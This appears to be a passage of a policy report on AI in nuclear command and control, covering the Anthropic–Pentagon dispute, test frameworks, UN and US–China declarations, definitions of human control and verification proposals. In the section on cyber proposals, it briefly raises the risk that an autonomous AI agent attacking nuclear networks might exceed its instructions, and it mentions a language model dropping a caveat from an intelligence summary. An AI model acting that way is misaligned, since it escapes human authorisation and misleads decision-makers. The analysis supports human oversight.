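The government's case rests on a principle that few people in a democracy would reject: elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should set military policy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Musk's decisions about Starlink in Ukraine support that argument. Anthropic accepts the principle too. Amodei wrote in February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

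Anthropic's case rests on another reasonable principle, that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use where it expects the product to fail. The supplier often knows more about such failures than the buyer. But a crane maker states a maximum load and leaves the customer responsible for exceeding it. Anthropic could similarly have declared Claude unfit for autonomous weapons and let the Pentagon take the risk. Instead it prohibited that use, which protects people who would suffer from a failure but have no say in the contract.

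The two principles conflict only when the government can't easily buy elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a good answer if there are several suppliers, but if every leading supplier imposed the same limit, their contracts would in effect set military policy.

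Whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon is partly an engineering question, and the two sides could have agreed on a test. The surveillance limit rested more on civil rights and gaps in the law, where an AI company has no special authority. Duffy argues that Congress should decide such questions, and her argument also applies to nuclear planning.

The worst lesson a supplier could draw from the Anthropic case, in terms of nuclear risk, is to keep quiet about its product's weaknesses. Although the appeals court did not penalise Anthropic for warning that Claude was unreliable, a sales manager who followed the case might hesitate to put such a warning in writing.

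### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common test for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and in warhead maintenance. The Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, Strategic Command, DARPA and the NNSA would write it. Evaluators would measure how often a model produces made-up facts when given realistic military data. They would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack it as an enemy might. Uses that could affect escalation would face stricter oversight than uses such as modelling how warheads age.

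These are sensible tests, and the proposal names the offices responsible for them. However, Strategic Command would apply the framework with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose job includes expanding the department's use of AI. That office awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement, so it would sometimes be judging its own purchases. The proposal would also give the office and DARPA a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. This would bring AI expertise to the council but would not make the evaluators independent.

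The framework's larger gap is that an assessment begins only when someone proposes adding AI to a nuclear system. The railway summaries would not be assessed, because nobody would see them as part of such a system. To include them, the rule would have to cover AI according to where its output goes, and require any office that regularly supplies information to nuclear planners to declare the AI it uses.

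Shaw and colleagues want Congress to create a commission on nuclear security and new technology, modelled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In March 2021, that commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI, but the 2022 review included such a commitment. This precedent shows that a commission can change declared policy in under two years. Purchasing rules are harder to write and go out of date sooner, because suppliers may replace their models several times while a commission is still taking evidence.

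They also propose an accelerator to bring commercial AI quickly into nuclear security work. It would be modelled on the Space Development Agency, whose motto means "always faster". But faster adoption would leave less time for the tests that the Federation of American Scientists wants, unless Congress made funding depend on passing them.

Several of their interviewees suggested including AI companies in frequent war games, which would be cheap and could start soon. Michael's missile question was already a small war game, but the people taking part were negotiating a contract. In a proper exercise, officers and engineers could find out what happens when a model refuses a request, a new version contradicts the old one, or a supplier goes bankrupt, and then write contract terms to cover those cases. The organisers would have to keep companies from using the games as sales demonstrations.

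Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It addresses what happens after the president has decided. The 2022 review went further, with a promise of a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, but a later administration can change that promise without Congress's approval. The Pentagon's statement to the Post in February 2026 mentioned only decisions on whether to use the weapons.

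Congress could put the word "informing" into law, along with the disclosure rule Shanahan proposed. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. A supplier that can't see its customer's prompts would have little to report from classified networks, so the Pentagon would have to keep those incident records itself.

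## International rules on AI and nuclear command, and what they leave out

A law passed by Congress would bind only American forces, but a president also has to worry about how much a rival has automated. Governments have begun to make public promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but none of these promises is a treaty, and they differ in what they cover.

| Date | Who made the statement | What people should control | Status |
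|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint policy statement |
| September 2024 | States at a summit on military AI, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States | Nuclear decision-making | Voluntary |
| November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement |
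| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | NC3 systems | Not binding; no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| May 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgement playing "a decisive role" | National report |
| May 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National report |
| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Speech at the UN |
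| December 2026 | 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons in general | Appeal to the nuclear-armed states |

### Promises by the nuclear-armed states

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the best-known promise on AI and nuclear command, and one of the narrowest. It does not cover early warning, intelligence or planning, so a government could hand all of those to software without breaking it.

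In a working paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in the SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that governments have not yet specified which actions count as critical.

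Governments can also drop such wording quietly. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the US State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 promise, but that the published version left it out. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. The Trump administration has since used similar words in its report to the 2026 NPT review, going further than the Pentagon did in its statement to The Washington Post three months earlier.

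Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position. Russia's report to the NPT review in May 2026 calls the decisive role of human judgement "an immutable constant". *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that an Indian delegate told a UN committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has described how its systems put this into practice.

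The broadest promise may be an unwritten one between the United States and China. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI. By China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would cover conventional targeting as well as nuclear launch. But the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, neither government can hold the other to it, and officers have nothing to turn into orders.

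### Resolution 80/23

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly:

- demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons;
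- urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this, and confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use;
- called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums;
- put the subject on its agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026.

The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and nuclear command is not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Britain, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North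 Korea, Russia and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The nuclear-armed states gave different reasons, according to a January 2026 summary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond NC3 and did not account for differences in how countries run their systems and how much they disclose.

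The Western objection has some basis, because the preamble mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament but not its potential to improve warning or reduce false alarms. But the three Western governments had already promised human involvement in much the same activities, so their votes don't show that they want machines to take over those activities. RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

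A separate resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, which suggests that their reservations were about the nuclear subject. The United States opposed both resolutions. It warned that the general one could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

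### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The NPT review conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The conference president decided not to put the eight-page draft forward, so the dispute over Iran also prevented the adoption of anything the parties might have agreed on other subjects.

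During preparations for the conference in 2025, a group of non-nuclear states called the Stockholm Initiative submitted a paper warning that design flaws, biased data or deliberate misuse of AI could lead to nuclear use. But the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

The treaty banning nuclear weapons held its first review conference that winter. On 4 December its 75 parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the dangers, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, the Associated Press reported. The declaration usefully names early warning, which the US–China statement leaves out. But none of the parties has nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

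### What "human control" could mean

Governments disagree about what nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. If both countries promised to keep NC3 under human control, the American promise might cover early-warning satellites that the Chinese promise left out.

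Diplomats have argued about human control for longer in talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. A 2024 UN report on those talks, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists what an operator needs, including enough information to judge the situation, the power to limit targets, area and duration, and the ability to interrupt or switch off the weapon. Not all of this applies to nuclear forces, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Russia rejects any talk of "meaningful" control, and Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the context. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and some American specialists consider "human in the loop" misleading because it suggests constant supervision.

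The phrase can describe at least three arrangements that would behave very differently in a false alarm.

An authoriser has to act before a launch can happen. If she is asleep, cut off or undecided, the missiles stay where they are.

If an officer has a veto, a launch goes ahead unless the officer acts to stop it. A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders might prefer this arrangement, because it could still retaliate. But if a telephone line broke during a false alarm, the officer might be unable to stop the launch, which could start a nuclear war.

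A dependent authoriser has the same legal power as any other, but everything he knows about the attack comes from a machine's assessment that he can't check in time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three officers each face 100 false alarms. The first must authorise any launch, has evidence independent of the machine, and wrongly approves one. The second can only veto a launch. He judges just as well as the first, but five of his orders to stop arrive too late, so about six launches go ahead. The third must also authorise any launch but relies on the machine, and he wrongly approves ten. Other figures would change the order, but a person with full formal authority can be more dangerous than one with only a veto.

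The dependent authoriser fully satisfies the US–China statement, because a human makes the decision. A government might claim that a veto satisfies it too, but Resolution 80/23 would rule that out, because the system would start the launch by itself. Only the promise about "informing" decisions could exclude the dependent authoriser, and only if governments take it to mean that people must be able to check an assessment before they pass it on.

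Short decision times can make human control of nuclear weapons depend on software. During the fighting in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. An officer with half a minute can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows. Russia's doctrine lists the receipt of data on a missile launch among its conditions for nuclear use, so a leader who followed it would also be relying on whatever software had produced the data.

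### Four proposals and what outsiders could check

Two specialists in a long-running US–China dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026. The Straits Times reported that neither government had endorsed the proposals. Kimball has proposed physically separating AI from launch systems as a further safeguard.

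Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. They could begin by classifying a dozen invented systems, such as a program that launches weapons unless an officer stops it within two minutes. This would immediately reveal any disagreement without either country having to describe a real system, but it could not establish which kind of system either country operates. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states regularly report the AI tools they use to a standing group of government experts. The experts could compare those reports with published doctrine and budgets, though they would probably miss a careful lie.

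**No autonomous cyberattacks on NC3.** Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. The aim is sensible, because an AI agent might exceed its instructions and the victim could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. But this also means the victim could not verify compliance, since even if it found the intrusion, the code would seldom show whether a person had approved it.

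A ban on all cyber operations against NC3 would be easier to monitor, since any intrusion would break it. Wan notes that Russia and the United States had initial discussions about this in 2021. But the ban would also forbid spying on NC3 networks, and governments value that spying. A victim would have to reveal what it can detect in order to accuse a rival, and it would have to give rivals something like a target list in order to specify which networks are protected. Shared systems make a ban harder still, because an attacker might enter a conventional network without knowing that nuclear forces use it.

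Jiang proposes an **incident hotline**, a dedicated military line on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. This is the easiest proposal to verify, because each side can place test calls at random hours and record how long the other takes to answer, without learning anything secret. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents after the September summit, according to Axios.

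Getting someone to answer a hotline in a crisis is harder. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline would work better if both governments agreed on a few standard messages that duty officers could send without asking for approval, though the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe them.

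Kimball wants AI that assists early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority, so that a software error could not fire a missile. He would also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. Each country could adopt the separation for its own safety without waiting for others, but proving it to a rival would be very difficult. Inspectors would have to trace one of the country's most secret networks, and missing a single cable would invalidate their findings.

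Inspectors have sometimes verified facts about nuclear weapons without learning secrets. Under the New START treaty, they counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Software and network connections are harder to verify because a technician can change them the day after inspectors leave. A government could more easily demonstrate a mechanical step, such as a switch that two people must turn by hand, on a model of its launch equipment. That would show how the equipment is meant to work, but not that every site uses it.

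Even perfect separation would not keep a misleading assessment out of a leader's briefing.

### What the promises leave out

Nearly all of these commitments concern the launch decision or the nuclear command system, so governments and companies could observe every one of them and still create much of the risk. Ukraine broke none of them when its drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. India broke none when it fired missiles at a base near Pakistan's nuclear command, and neither did the people who made fake videos of that conflict. It also would not break them if a company sold images revealing mobile launchers, or if a language model left a caveat out of an intelligence summary.

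Pakistan's complaint about Resolution 80/23 was therefore fair, whatever Pakistan's motives. The supplier regimes cover some of the relevant goods, but their members meet separately and control exports, not how armed forces use the products.

Companies build or run many of these systems but have no vote in the General Assembly or at NPT conferences. They can take part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. Kimball says the summits have done important work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons.

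### SIPRI's proposals

Su and colleagues suggest starting with the nuclear-armed states. These governments would tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then work out what human oversight requires for each nuclear function, from warning to targeting. Testing and safety standards would have to support the resulting principles. Su and colleagues favour small, easily achieved steps because an early success would show that governments are still interested.

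In his January 2026 paper, Wan looks beyond NC3. He wants states with and without nuclear weapons to map how a crisis might escalate across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and public information. Suppose a country moves a spacecraft, without warning, close to a rival's satellite that also serves nuclear forces. The country may consider the move routine, while the rival may see it as preparation for an attack. Wan points out that the two have no shared experience from which to judge which reading is normal, and that even ministries within one government may disagree. Mapping would mean asking each participant beforehand how it would interpret the manoeuvre and what response it would consider proportionate.

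He would begin with allies and like-minded states, through war games and joint exercises, and bring in rivals when relations improve. This order is realistic, but allies are the least likely to misread one another dangerously. Talks with rivals are also risky, because a government that admits which losses it fears most shows an enemy where to apply pressure, and one that marks a threshold too clearly may invite actions just short of it. Participants could limit the risk by discussing fictional countries and satellites.

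Wan also wants governments to consult companies regularly. Kimball is more sceptical. He says the heads of powerful AI companies have a moral duty to help but can't be counted on, because they profit from the technology. The two positions are compatible if companies supply information and governments write the rules. Companies can tell diplomats things they need to know, such as whether a satellite operator can exclude one customer or whether a model's owner can see how an army uses it.

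For the longer term, Wan recommends creating a body to follow scientific developments that could upset the nuclear balance. The NPT has no equivalent to the scientific advisory board of the treaty banning chemical weapons.

### The case against wider rules

Many of the relevant technologies have no feature an inspector could look for. The same software can find a tank or a missile launcher, and a supplier can change it overnight. A treaty limiting AI that threatens nuclear forces would depend almost entirely on trust, and a country that complied might fall behind one that cheated. Wan thinks limits on new capabilities are unlikely. Nuclear-armed states want an advantage over one another, and states without nuclear weapons want cheap technology that offsets their weakness.

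Critics also fear that wider rules would slow useful work. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, while the Chinese government argues that AI safety should not become an excuse for technological barriers. A badly written rule could do harm. For example, a rule that defined "human control" as a person approving every step in early warning would forbid the software that has filtered satellite signals since the 1970s, and might make false alarms more common.

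These objections are much stronger against limits on technology than against rules of behaviour. Other countries can see whether a spacecraft keeps its distance from a warning satellite, whether a government announces a missile test, and whether anyone answers a hotline. Checking these things doesn't require access to software or delay a product. Wan's best precedent is the set of agreements that navies use to avoid incidents at sea. Norway and Russia updated theirs in 2021 to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles, which shows that wary neighbours can extend old rules to new technology. But that was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and relations between Russia and the West are now much worse.

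Negotiations on autonomous weapons suggest how long a more ambitious agreement might take. After twelve years of talks, governments agreed in November 2026 to work towards regulations by 2028. They made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, and Russia's opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
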